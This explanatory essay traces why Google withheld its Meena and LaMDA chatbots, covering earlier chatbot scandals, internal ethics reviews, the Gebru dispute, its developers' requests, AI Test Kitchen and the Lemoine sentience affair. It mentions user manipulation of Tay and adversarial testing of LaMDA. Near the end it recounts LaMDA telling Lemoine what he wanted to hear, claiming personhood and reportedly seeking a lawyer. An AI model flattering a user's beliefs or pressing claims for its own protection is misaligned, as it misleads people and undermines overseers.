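Press coverage of these systems focused on their worst outputs. One remark about Jews by BlenderBot 3 made the news, despite the millions of acceptable replies it had given. The risk is greater for a large company because its chatbot writes more replies. If only one reply in 100,000 were offensive, a service that wrote ten million replies a day would produce 100 offensive ones daily, and a screenshot of any one of them would be enough for a story.

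A chatbot's failure also stays associated with the company that released it. In November 2022, more than six years after Tay, The Conversation compared Galactica with "Microsoft's infamous racist chatbot". Coverage linked Meena to Tay before any outsider had used Meena. ETCentric's *Google Debuts Chatbot with Natural Conversational Ability* (2020) reported Google's decision not to demonstrate Meena publicly yet, then mentioned Tay in the next sentence. Some Google employees had worried about chatbots since Tay, according to Fox Business. Kantrowitz reported in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* that Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, said Tay weighed on the company's leaders too.

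Of the cases described here, only Tay, XiaoIce, Google Photos and Duplex came early enough that they could have influenced Google's early decisions about Meena and LaMDA. BlenderBot 3 appeared when Google was about to open AI Test Kitchen, and Galactica appeared two weeks before ChatGPT.

### Did the failures do lasting harm?

There is little evidence that these failures did much commercial damage. Microsoft released another English-language chatbot, Zo, less than nine months after Tay. XiaoIce grew from 20 million users in August 2015 to 150 million a year later, though many of them were in China, where the government blocks Twitter, and they may never have heard of Tay. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave some users disturbing replies in early 2023, the company shortened the conversations and kept the service open. Google also kept Photos and Duplex running after making changes to them.

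Meta released its next major language model, Llama, three months after withdrawing Galactica. It was more careful with Llama and made researchers fill out a form to get access. LeCun said this was because people "threw vitriol at our face" the last time. Somebody leaked the model online within about a week anyway. ChatGPT also stated falsehoods confidently, as Galactica had, but it reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months.

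These cases may still understate the risk to Google, which had its search business to protect. Tay, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica were free experiments with no sales to lose, and Microsoft and Meta may have limited the damage by quickly withdrawing Tay and Galactica. Lost business is also a poor measure of some of the harm. The Google Photos error hurt the people in the pictures whether or not anyone stopped using the app.

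### Did Tay's case apply to Meena and LaMDA?

Tay could pick up abuse from one user and repeat it to others, but Meena and LaMDA could not because Google trained them on fixed collections of text. A user's messages affected the replies in that conversation but did not change the model for everyone else. Google could have collected conversations for later training, as Meta did with BlenderBot 3, but it would have had time to remove the bad ones first.

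Such filtering helps, though not completely. Shuster and colleagues described an experiment in which Meta trained models on feedback from simulated groups of users. With only helpful users, the error rate after ordinary training was 4%. When half of the users were trolls, it rose to 31%. The best method for detecting and removing the trolls' contributions reduced it to 12%.

A chatbot that does not learn from its users can still be offensive. Meena's training conversations probably still contained some abuse after Google's filtering, and even a fixed model can obey an instruction like "repeat after me". BlenderBot 3 is the closer comparison. It was about the size of LaMDA, did not update itself during conversations and had a safety filter, but it still embarrassed Meta within days. LaMDA's safety score is not comparable with BlenderBot 3's 2.4%, because Google's rules were broader, but it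 leaves little doubt that determined users would have found unsafe replies to share.

Users of a private chatbot would have had to share its replies themselves for others to see them, whereas Tay posted its replies publicly from an account that Microsoft ran. This was a small protection, because screenshots could spread quickly, as they did with BlenderBot 3.

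## How did Google's review process and its dispute with its ethics researchers affect release?

Google had been reviewing AI projects for ethical problems since 2018, and LaMDA went through eleven of these reviews. The reviews probably slowed its release, but Google has not said how long they took or how many were unfavorable. In late 2020 the company fell out with the leaders of its ethics research team over a paper on the dangers of large language models. That dispute made a launch more awkward, but it cannot have started the delay, because Google had decided months earlier not to let the public try Meena.

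### The AI Principles

The reviews grew out of a protest by Google employees. The company had developed AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to stop, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. Dozens then resigned, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google reportedly agreed not to renew the contract, and on 7 June 2018 Pichai published the AI Principles.

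Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) lists seven objectives. Google's AI should:

1. be socially beneficial, with likely benefits that substantially exceed the foreseeable risks
2. not introduce unfair bias or make it worse
3. be designed with safety in mind and tested for it
4. stay accountable, with ways for people to give feedback and appeal
5. include privacy in its design
6. uphold high standards of scientific excellence
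7. be available for uses that accord with these principles.

Google also ruled out four kinds of technology: those likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose breaks widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It dropped this list in 2025.

None of these clearly covered a chatbot. Even the ban on harmful technologies had an exception where Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Someone at Google therefore had to weigh a chatbot's benefits against its risks, and the Principles set no standard for how safe it had to be.

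### How a review worked

Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) describes the review in roughly these steps:

1. Any employee could request a review of a product, research paper, partnership or other idea. A central team also looked through planned projects for risky ones.
2. Reviewers considered how the Principles applied and looked for precedents in earlier cases. They included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time.
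3. The reviewers consulted other experts if necessary and recommended changes, and the project team adjusted its plans.
4. The central team decided how to proceed. If a case was difficult and could affect several products, it went to a council of senior executives, who could order major changes or stop the project.

This council, the Advanced Technology Review Council, had a rotating membership of product, research and business executives, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). Nobody outside the company could overrule it. Google said in December 2018 that it would add an external advisory group, but dissolved the group in April 2019, little more than a week after announcing its members. Some parts of the company had extra committees. At Google Cloud, four senior executives reviewed proposed custom AI deals, and all four had to agree.

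Google completed more than 100 reviews in the first six months, as VentureBeat reported, and its later reports speak of "hundreds". They do not give the number of refusals. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) says only that most reviews ended in approval if the project team applied the reviewers' suggestions. The yearly reports do describe some individual cases:

| Project | What Google decided |
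|---|---|
| General-purpose facial recognition service, 2018 | Held it back, and later offered vetted media companies a tool that recognises only celebrities |
| Research on imitating voices, 2019 report | Published the paper but kept the code and models private |
| Software for judging creditworthiness, 2019 | Refused, because it could disadvantage people by race or gender |
| Face recognition in a home device, 2020 report | Launched it, switched off by default |
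| Research on fooling deepfake detectors, 2020 | Published the paper but kept the model private |
| Imagen, an image generator, 2022 | Did not release it to the public |

When people could misuse its research, Google usually compromised by publishing the findings and withholding the model. It did the same with Meena and LaMDA, so it was not treating chatbots unusually strictly.

In December 2018 a Google spokesperson confirmed that Dragonfly, a project to build a censored search engine for China, had not gone through the new review process, according to a Business Insider story that Pulse Kenya carried. Work on Dragonfly had begun before the Principles existed, but they seemed to be designed for that kind of project.

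### From the Principles to LaMDA's safety score

The Principles also affected how Google tested LaMDA, because the research team based the chatbot's safety rules on them. Both the Principles and the rules in Google's LaMDA paper aim to avoid "unjust impacts on people, particularly those related to sensitive characteristics", but the rules add age, caste, immigration status and veteran status, among others, to the list of characteristics and leave out income and political belief. The rules on harm turn the general aim of safety into specific bans, for instance on promoting gambling or explaining how to commit a violent assault. The rules on misinformation and divisive opinions have no close counterpart among the Principles' seven objectives. They barred LaMDA from saying anything that a reader could take as support for a political party or candidate.

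The resulting score covered only part of what a reviewer had to consider. It did not measure whether people could give feedback or appeal, which was part of accountability, or whether the chatbot's benefits exceeded its risks, so even if LaMDA had never broken a rule, somebody would still have had to decide whether to release it.

### On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots

While Google was developing LaMDA, some of its researchers were questioning whether companies should build such large models. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a 12-person AI ethics team at Google. Gebru was known for helping to show that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. They wrote a paper on the risks of ever larger language models with Emily Bender of the University of Washington and four others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* appeared in March 2021 (Bender, Gebru and colleagues,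 2021).

One of the paper's four main arguments is that training large models takes a lot of energy and money, while the people most exposed to climate change seldom benefit from the results. Bender and colleagues asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives to bear the environmental harm from English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi, the local language. They cited an estimate that developing one model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about five tonnes a year for an average person. That estimate included an automated search for the best design, and it would have been a poor guide to LaMDA, since Google later put the emissions from all of LaMDA's training at about 26 tonnes.

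Bender and colleagues also argued that training data taken from the web does not represent everyone, however much of it there is, because some groups write more of it than others. Men made up 67% of Reddit users in the United States, and surveys found that women and girls made up at most 15% of Wikipedia's contributors. Filtering can make this worse. Deleting every page that contains certain sexual words removes pornography, but it also removes some of what gay and transgender people write about themselves. The researchers recommended collecting only as much data as a team could properly document.

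They also warned that researchers were putting too much effort into beating language tests with bigger models. In their view, a language model combines words based on how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means involving chance.

The last argument is the most relevant to chatbots. People naturally read meaning into fluent text, even when nobody meant anything by it. The text may repeat prejudices, and someone could use a model to produce extremist propaganda with little effort. Errors can also do harm because they are fluent. Bender and colleagues gave the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Their strongest warning was about systems that "aim to believably mimic humans", which describes both Meena and LaMDA.

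Bender and colleagues wanted developers to consider the likely harms of a language model before starting work on it, for example by imagining that the project had failed and working out why. They did not call for a ban on language models. Their advice would have affected what Google built as well as what it released.

### The two departures

In late November 2020, Google executive Megan Kacholia called Gebru into a last-minute video meeting and gave her a "jarring command" (Simonite, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, 2021). Gebru said Google ordered her not to publish the paper and fired her after she questioned the order. Google said it had accepted her resignation and brought it forward (Reuters, in Insurance Journal, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’*, 2020, for both accounts).

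Jeff Dean, the head of research, said the paper dwelled on potential harms without discussing ongoing work to reduce them. The published version does mention efforts to make models smaller and training more efficient, but Dean was commenting on an earlier draft.

Gebru announced on Twitter on 2 December that Google had forced her out, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). A later MIT Technology Review article (2020) reported that more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people outside the company had signed a petition against her dismissal by 15 December.

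The paper came out with four names on it, including the transparent pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to a note at the end, seven people had written it, but some "were required by their employer to remove their names". In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, slides for a talk that September, Bender (2021) credited Mitchell and three other co-authors whose names were missing from the paper: Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

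Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by taking confidential documents. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

### The check on "sensitive topics"

Google had also begun to check some research papers more closely before publication. Three employees told Reuters that the policy began in June 2020, several months before the dispute with Gebru. Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they studied certain subjects, including bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China, Covid-19, religion and systems that recommend content.

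In at least three cases, Google asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light, according to Insurance Journal. A senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone". In their draft, they raised concerns that these systems could promote disinformation and unfair results. In the published version, they wrote instead that the systems could promote accurate information and fairness, and they removed all references to Google products.

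One of the papers showed that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training data, including a page from a Harry Potter book. The researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. Google published the paper after the researchers removed a discussion of how such copying might break copyright or European privacy law.

Mitchell, who was still at Google, told Reuters that blocking research for reasons other than its quality would be "a serious problem of censorship". Dean pointed out that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Reuters could not determine whether the new check had covered Gebru's paper.

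This check was separate from the AI Principles reviews. It affected what researchers could write but did not directly affect whether Google could launch a chatbot.

### Did the formal reviews delay LaMDA?

In 2021, Google's executive council allowed research on large language models to continue "cautiously", but ruled that the company should not launch any such model without a full AI Principles review. That ruling covered LaMDA, and it is the best evidence that the review process and the dispute affected release. Executives also reportedly told LaMDA's developers at least once that the chatbot did not meet company standards for safety and fairness.

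Google said in 2022 that LaMDA had been through eleven separate reviews. The concerns it listed included fairness, factual accuracy and people's tendency to see human traits in a machine. The number of reviews doesn't show how much time they added. Google reviewed papers and datasets as well as products, so some of the eleven may have had little to do with a public launch. Reviewers also approved the AI Test Kitchen app in 2022, so they were willing to allow a release if it was limited enough.

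Google gave a fuller account of how it handled Imagen, which makes pictures from written descriptions. At first it blocked the system from depicting people, even in internal tests. This disappointed employees who tried it, especially because similar systems from other companies could draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that existing software could reliably detect the realistic ones. Google then allowed pictures of people as long as their faces weren't photorealistic. It still kept Imagen from the public because the system favoured lighter skin and showed many professions in line with Western gender stereotypes.

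The Imagen case suggests that a review could lead Google to refuse a release because of faults found in tests. The refusal was open to change as testers found ways to reduce the risk. If LaMDA's reviews were similar, some of the review time went into improving the chatbot, and Google was not simply holding back a finished product.

### Did the dispute make a launch riskier?

The dispute could not have been the original cause of Google's caution, because Google declined to demonstrate Meena to outsiders in January 2020, ten months before Gebru left.

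The dispute could still have prolonged the delay. After December 2020, any offensive reply from a Google chatbot would have exposed the company to the accusation that it had pushed out the researcher who warned about such replies. Many Google employees had signed the petition and might have made the same accusation. The executive council also discussed large language models in the year after Gebru's departure, though the progress of rival models would have been reason enough to do so.

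This evidence is circumstantial. Employees later said that past controversies had made executives wary, but the effect of the Gebru dispute is hard to separate from those of Maven, Google Photos and Tay. Google also publicized its language models despite the dispute, presenting LaMDA at its developer conference less than six months after Gebru left.

### Did Google lose people it needed?

Google lost both leaders of its ethics research team within three months. They understood the risks of language models well and could have helped find LaMDA's faults before a launch. Other researchers may have become less willing to report problems after seeing what happened to them.

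But much of the expertise stayed at Google. Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson, whose names were missing from the Stochastic Parrots paper, all co-wrote the LaMDA paper, which cites their earlier work with Gebru in its discussion of bias. In 2021 Google also merged dozens of research and technical teams into one organisation for responsible AI, which it said was growing to 200 experts. After what it called the departure of "a prominent researcher", Google changed its research review process to make it more consistent and transparent.

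There is little sign, then, that a shortage of staff held LaMDA back. The departures of Gebru and Mitchell, both critics of large language models, may even have reduced resistance inside the company to releasing one.

### Did the ethics staff have any real power?

The dismissals suggest that Google's ethics researchers had very little power. Executives could order a paper withdrawn and remove the team's leaders within months. The sensitive-topics check gave public relations staff a say over ethics research. On this reading, Google kept LaMDA back because executives feared bad publicity, and the ethical reviews mainly gave them a more respectable reason to cite.

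This reading is persuasive about the researchers but less so about the reviewers, who were different people. Gebru and Mitchell's team studied AI and published papers. The central Responsible Innovation team ran the AI Principles reviews, and it grew after Gebru and Mitchell left. In 2022 Google moved the review team into its compliance office. This made the team a more regular part of the organisation, but it may also have encouraged the team to consider risks to Google as much as risks to the public.

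The reviewers also had some successes that fear of publicity doesn't easily explain. Google Cloud's refusal to build credit-scoring software is probably the best example. Customers had proposed several such projects, so Google lost business by turning them down, and few outsiders would have noticed if it had accepted. Fear of discrimination lawsuits may have played a part, but the committee had identified a real risk to borrowers and acted on it.

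The reviewers' concerns and the executives' fears mostly supported the same decision, to hold LaMDA back. An inaccurate or biased chatbot would have been bad for users and embarrassing for Google. Fear of bad publicity probably influenced the final decision more than concern for users did, since the executives who made it were also responsible for the business. It is harder to say whether reviewers could have stopped a launch that those executives badly wanted, because before ChatGPT the executives did not want one.

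## What did the chatbot team ask for, and what was it told?

The team asked Google to let outside researchers use its chatbot, to build it into Google Assistant, and to let the public try it. Google experimented with the chatbot for Assistant but refused to give outsiders access. The only specific reason on record is that the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021. In August 2022, Google let small groups of outsiders try LaMDA, but restricted it so heavily that the company could learn little about how people would use an open chatbot.

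Most of what outsiders know about these requests comes from a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article, which Fox Business republished. The article gives few dates and relies mostly on unnamed sources.

| Request | Answer | Reason recorded | Who described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release of Meena, like that of OpenAI's GPT-2 | Refused | Did not meet the AI Principles on safety and fairness | Gaurav Nemade, the product manager |
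| Access for outside researchers | Refused | Google's post of January 2020 cited safety and bias | Unnamed people, and Google's post |
| Use in Google Assistant, from 2020 | Experiments only | None | Unnamed people |
| Public demonstration | Refused, though Google played two recordings in May 2021 | None for this request | Unnamed people |

### A side project on borrowed chips

De Freitas had wanted to build chatbots since his childhood in Brazil. Others at Google had tried before him, including Ray Kurzweil, a computer scientist who joined in 2013 and worked on several. One of Kurzweil's chatbots, Danielle, was based on a novel he was writing. In *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023), an interview on the No Priors podcast, Shazeer recalled that De Freitas moved to Google Brain because he had read about neural language models and thought they could produce a chatbot that would talk about anything.

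Google gave De Freitas few staff. He began Meena as a "20% project", under a custom that encourages employees to spend a fifth of their time on work they choose. He then recruited colleagues to help in their 20% time, and Shazeer said some of them ignored their day jobs to work on it.

De Freitas found computing power in the same way. Shazeer told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview, *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, that each researcher at Google Brain had one credit for the company's specialised chips and could pool it with other people's. De Freitas asked colleagues for their credits. Shazeer noticed the project when he saw an unfamiliar name on the scoreboard with 30 credits, which suggests that about 30 people had given up their share. De Freitas could apparently do much of the work on Meena with little support from executives, but he needed their permission to release it.

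Meena was popular inside Google. Shazeer called it an "internal viral sensation", and Dean told Dwarkesh Patel that many employees stuck at home during the pandemic enjoyed chatting with it over lunch. This was some evidence that people would like the product, but employees were unlikely to post its worst replies on Twitter, as outside users might.

### Shazeer's memo

Shazeer had been calling for much larger language models since before he worked on Meena. In slides from 2018, which Shazeer (2025), in *Hot Chips Keynote*, showed again seven years later, he estimated the computing power needed to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in one week. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and a week has about 600,000 seconds:

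6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ ÷ 600,000 ≈ 10¹⁷ operations per second

That was about a thousand times what he expected from one of the chip units Google rented out for $1.35 an hour. The next slide read "So build a supercomputer". Google eventually trained a model of this size, LaMDA. In 2025 Shazeer added a slide that read "I Told You So" after the old ones.

After Meena, Shazeer wrote an internal memo titled "Meena Eats The World", for which only second-hand accounts are available. Patel and Nishball (2023) wrote in *Google Gemini Eats The World* that he predicted language models would become part of people's lives in many ways and would use most of the world's computing power, and that decision makers mostly ignored the memo or even laughed at it. According to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, the Journal reported a bolder prediction, that Meena could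 replace Google's search engine and earn trillions of dollars.

Shazeer wanted a popular product partly because it would help him get money for research. He thought the surest way to improve language models was to spend a billion dollars on one instead of a million, and that nobody would do so until they had seen a "massively valuable application" (Shazeer and Wang, 2023, *Universally Accessible Intelligence*). A public chatbot could have been that application, but without one he had to argue for the spending in writing.

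The memo looks far-sighted in hindsight, which Patel and Nishball had when they wrote about it nine months after ChatGPT appeared. An executive reading it in 2020 would have had to weigh its predictions against the performance of a chatbot that got the casts of films wrong. Meena's technical advantage also lasted only months, until OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which had more than 65 times as many parameters.

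### The request for a limited release

The Meena team wanted a limited release like that of OpenAI's GPT-2. Nemade told the Journal that Google's leaders rejected the proposal because the chatbot did not meet the AI Principles on safety and fairness.

Google's public explanation, in the blog post of 28 January 2020, was similar. Google called "tackling safety and bias" in the models "a key focus area for us" and said that "given the challenges related to this", it was "not currently releasing an external research demo". It said it was still weighing the risks and benefits of sharing the trained model and "may choose to make it available in the coming months", but it never did.

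De Freitas, whose full surname is De Freitas Adiwardana, was one of the post's two authors. He wanted to release Meena but had to explain publicly why Google was not releasing it. The post is therefore good evidence of the company's position, but it may not show what he thought of that position.

The Journal also reported that De Freitas and Shazeer pushed to give outside researchers access. This may have been the same proposal, since OpenAI's limited release was also for researchers. The executives' objection would have been weaker here than for a public launch, because researchers could have helped find the safety problems. But sharing a model is hard to undo, as Meta found in 2023 when someone leaked Llama.

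No one has reported that the executives told the team what would have been good enough. The team improved on Meena's scores with LaMDA, but it had no published target that would have obliged Google to reconsider.

### Google Assistant

Starting in 2020, De Freitas and Shazeer also looked for ways to put the chatbot into Google Assistant, which people mostly used for simple tasks such as checking the weather and scheduling appointments. This request got further than their others. The Assistant team began experiments in which LaMDA answered questions, according to people familiar with the work. Executives stopped short of a public demonstration, and the Journal gave no reason.

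Dean's later account suggests a reason for Google's caution. He told Dwarkesh Patel that Google had looked at chatbots "from a search perspective", in which the right answer should ideally come up every time, and that the models "were not near that bar". They also sometimes said offensive things. Dean was describing Google's general view five years later, and he had reason to defend decisions made while he was head of research. But the concern about accuracy fits LaMDA's low groundedness score.

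Shazeer saw a different problem with assistants. He told No Priors that a company with a single public persona has to keep it consistent and inoffensive, like the Queen of England, and "you're going to end up just being boring". By that reasoning, a chatbot that could banter about anything was an awkward fit for Assistant, even if it had got its facts right. When he said this, though, Shazeer was promoting a product that offered users many characters, so the argument favored his own product.

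### The demonstration that Google allowed

De Freitas and Shazeer later asked for a demo the public could use. Google instead played two recorded conversations with LaMDA at its developer conference in May 2021. In one, LaMDA spoke as Pluto and mentioned the New Horizons probe, which flew past in 2015. In the other, it spoke as a paper airplane and gave the record distance for a paper airplane flight. Pichai called the conversations "sensible and interesting" but warned that "it's still early research, so it doesn't get everything right", as SiliconANGLE reported.

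These were safe choices because what a chatbot said as a paper airplane would hurt or offend few people, and a recording could not go wrong on stage. Researchers had prepared them only days earlier, so the event was probably not part of a long-planned launch.

Google had promised a week earlier to double the size of its AI ethics group. In its post about LaMDA, it said its "highest priority" was to minimise risks such as bias and misuse, and it would keep examining the system "as we work to incorporate conversational abilities into more of our products". The company was telling the public to expect products based on LaMDA while refusing the developers' requests to let people try it.

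### Pichai's request and the departures

De Freitas and Shazeer began preparing to leave. Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but did not promise to release it, according to people familiar with the matter. They left anyway and incorporated their startup that November.

Shazeer has explained the decision several times. In an interview posted in January 2023, he said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". That September, he said there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". In a fuller machine transcript of the September talk, *Universally Accessible Intelligence with Character.ai's Noam Shazeer* (2023), he adds, "I was frustrated I couldn't launch at Google." He also complains that Google "forcibly renamed" Meena "over some sort of social justice thing", without explaining what he meant.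 Neither of these last two remarks is in the version that his interviewer's firm published.

He was less definite on No Priors. When asked why Google had not released LaMDA, he said "I would guess" it depended on how much a company risks compared with how much it could gain. He seems to have been inferring the executives' reasons, although he may just have been tactful.

Shazeer was running a startup that competed with large companies, so he had an interest in making them sound unable to launch anything. His interviewers had an interest too, because the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and one of the No Priors hosts had invested in his company. Still, colleagues told the Journal that he and De Freitas had given the same explanation when they left Google.

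Google later paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of his team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). The price reflects Shazeer's value to Google after ChatGPT, which Pichai could not have known in 2021.

### How reliable is this account?

The main facts are fairly secure because Google has not disputed them. A spokesman told the Journal that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that Google had barred it from wider release for various reasons over the years. His statement confirms several refusals but omits when they happened, who decided and what the other reasons were. De Freitas and Shazeer declined to be interviewed for the article.

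Nemade is the most useful witness to the first refusal, because Google thanked Nemade in its 2020 post for contributing to Meena and Nemade spoke to the Journal by name. But Nemade stopped working on the chatbot in 2020 and left Google in January 2022, according to Big Technology's *Sentient Or Not, Google’s LaMDA Chatbot Is Some Seriously Powerful Tech*, so Nemade may have had no first-hand knowledge of the later requests or of Pichai's conversation with De Freitas and Shazeer. The accounts of those events depend on anonymous sources whose positions readers do not know.

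Nemade has also given two explanations for Google's caution, citing the AI Principles to the Journal and telling Kantrowitz seven months later that public relations was "always top of mind for leaders". These can both be true, since the AI Principles were the reason leaders gave the team, while public relations was what Nemade thought worried them. Nemade was also convinced, in hindsight, that Google would have kept the technology to itself if OpenAI had not forced it to act.

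Google said in its defence that a research prototype is far from a reliable product. That is a reasonable answer to the requests for a public chatbot and for use in Assistant, but it does not explain why Google refused a limited release to researchers, who could have studied Meena as a prototype.

### AI Test Kitchen

By the time Google gave outsiders any access, De Freitas and Shazeer had been gone for months. Google had reportedly considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 but decided against it. It announced AI Test Kitchen that month instead. Voicebot's *Google Demos New Conversational AI Model and Opens AI Test Kitchen* (2022) reports that useful feedback from earlier testers prompted Google to set up the app.

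Before the app opened in August, Google had testers attack LaMDA to find new faults. They found "additional harmful, yet subtle, outputs", according to two Google managers quoted in ZDNet's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing*. The app opened first to small groups of Android users. iPhone users were to follow within weeks, and Google later extended the app to Australia as well as New Zealand. In *Aussies, join us in the AI Test Kitchen*, Google described the exercises as a rotating set that "aren't finished products".

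In two of the three exercises, the user picked a place or a goal and LaMDA supplied ideas or a list of tasks. LaMDA gave about half a dozen suggestions for starting a garden, including choosing a style, planting seeds, watering and dealing with pests, according to *Google Launches AI Test Kitchen for LaMDA Conversational AI* (2022). Only the third exercise, about dogs, was a conversation.

Users could therefore choose a subject or have a conversation, but not both in the same exercise. The app also had no exercise for answering general questions, drafting a letter or summarising a document.

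### What could Google learn from so narrow a test?

Google said it wanted to reduce inaccurate and offensive replies and keep LaMDA on topic, according to Android Central's *Google's AI Test Kitchen lets you teach its AI better conversational skills*. The app could help because users might type in places and goals that Google's testers had not thought of, and some would surely try to make LaMDA talk about something other than dogs.

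The app was much less suited to finding rare faults. If a fault occurs independently in one reply out of every 100,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replies is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

The chance of finding such a fault is about 10% in 10,000 replies and almost 100% in a million. By admitting people slowly, Google limited the number of replies and therefore its chance of finding such faults. Some faults might appear only in long conversations about subjects such as religion or a user's health, and the app would not have revealed those however many people used it.

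Meta had released BlenderBot 3 three weeks earlier with fewer restrictions, which brought it bad publicity but also the conversations it needed to train a better chatbot. By being more cautious, Google avoided most of the bad publicity but missed out on most of the data.

The biggest gap was in Google's chance to learn what people wanted from a chatbot. Dean told Dwarkesh Patel that the company "didn't quite appreciate" how useful chatbots could be for things nobody would ask a search engine, such as writing a note to a vet or summarising a text. Google could hardly have learned this from AI Test Kitchen, because the company had chosen the uses in advance.

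A narrow test can still be a sensible first step if the developer widens it as results come in. Google had planned to change the exercises over time and might eventually have allowed freer conversation. ChatGPT came out three months after the app opened, when outsiders were still limited to guided exercises.

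## What happened when an engineer said LaMDA was sentient?

On 11 June 2022 The Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed LaMDA was sentient, or able to have feelings. Google had suspended him days earlier for breaking its confidentiality policy, and it dismissed him in July. His main public evidence was an edited transcript in which LaMDA agreed with things he had suggested, and few AI researchers took it seriously. Lemoine later said the affair had prevented a Google launch, though he has described that launch in three different ways. By June 2022 Google had been refusing to release the chatbot for two years, so the affair probably reinforced that policy more than changed it.

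### What Lemoine was testing

Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In 2021 a safety team was checking whether LaMDA was safe enough to use in products. Lemoine told Futurism in 2023 that the team could not find people to test for bias, one of its many concerns, so his manager put his name forward. For one quarter, part of his job was to take LaMDA through conversations and activities and report anything prejudiced to the developers, who could then retrain the model.

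Lemoine also tried to make LaMDA play characters that Google had ruled out. The Post's article, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), reports that when he asked for a murderer, the most he could get was an actor who had played one on television. During conversations about religion, he noticed LaMDA talking about its rights and personhood, and he pressed it further. In one exchange he objected to a rule from Isaac Asimov's fiction because he thought it made robots slaves. The rule lets robots protect themselves only when this does not conflict with human orders or safety. LaMDA asked whether a butler was a slave. He replied that butlers get paid, and LaMDA answered that it needed no money because it was an AI. He said this apparent awareness of its own needs "led me down the rabbit hole".

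Lemoine, an ordained priest, told Tiku that he had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to run experiments to prove it. In April 2022 he sent top executives "Is LaMDA Sentient?", a document he had written with a collaborator. It was more guarded than he later was in public. It called LaMDA possibly the most intelligent artefact ever made, but on sentience it read "We can't answer that question definitively at this point", according to Popular Science's *Unpacking Google’s ‘sentient’ AI controversy*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into the claims and rejected them.

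### The suspension and the dismissal

Lemoine then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and told a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical activities at Google. He later said in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) that LaMDA had asked him to find the lawyer and that he had only made the introduction.

Google put the engineer on paid leave on 6 June for sharing confidential information with third parties, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Suspends AI Engineer Who Made Sentient Bot Claims* (2022). Before he lost access to his account, he wrote to a mailing list of 200 colleagues that LaMDA was "a sweet kid" and asked them to look after it, but nobody replied. He also published the transcript on his blog.

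Google dismissed Lemoine on 22 July. It said it had reviewed his claims extensively and called them "wholly unfounded", but it fired him for violating its employment and data security policies, CNN (2022) reported. In an earlier post titled "May be fired soon for doing AI ethics work", Lemoine had compared himself with Margaret Mitchell and others who had left Google's ethics group. Google had cited security rules in Mitchell's case too. But Lemoine had openly published internal material about an unreleased product, which most companies would treat as a serious breach whatever the employee believed.

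### The transcript as evidence

Lemoine and his collaborator assembled the transcript from nine conversations held over two days, though it reads like one continuous interview. They changed the order of some exchanges and left out tangents that they thought had no bearing on sentience. They disclosed these edits in the document, which they described as "intended to be enjoyable to read" and faithful to the original conversations, according to Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient*. Despite this disclosure, readers cannot tell how often LaMDA wandered off topic or whether it contradicted itself in the parts that were left out.

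Lemoine's questions were a bigger problem. He told LaMDA that he was "generally assuming" it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked if that was true. "Absolutely," it replied. "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." Dazed, which quoted the exchange, noted that LaMDA seemed to go back and forth on the subject or to tell Lemoine what he wanted to hear. When LaMDA said it liked and trusted him, Lemoine promised to make sure others treated it well. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025), a paper on how people reason with AI, uses the interview as a case study of a feedback loop in which LaMDA's replies reflected Lemoine's belief and he took them as confirmation.

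Tiku asked LaMDA a more neutral question, whether it ever thought of itself as a person, and got a different answer. It replied that it didn't, and that it thought of itself as "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine explained that Tiku had never treated it like a person, "so it thought you wanted it to be a robot". He may well be right, but that undermines his evidence, since LaMDA could equally have told him it was a person because he wanted it to be one.

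The point can be put in terms of probability. A piece of evidence changes the odds that something is true according to this rule:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if true) ÷ P(evidence if false)

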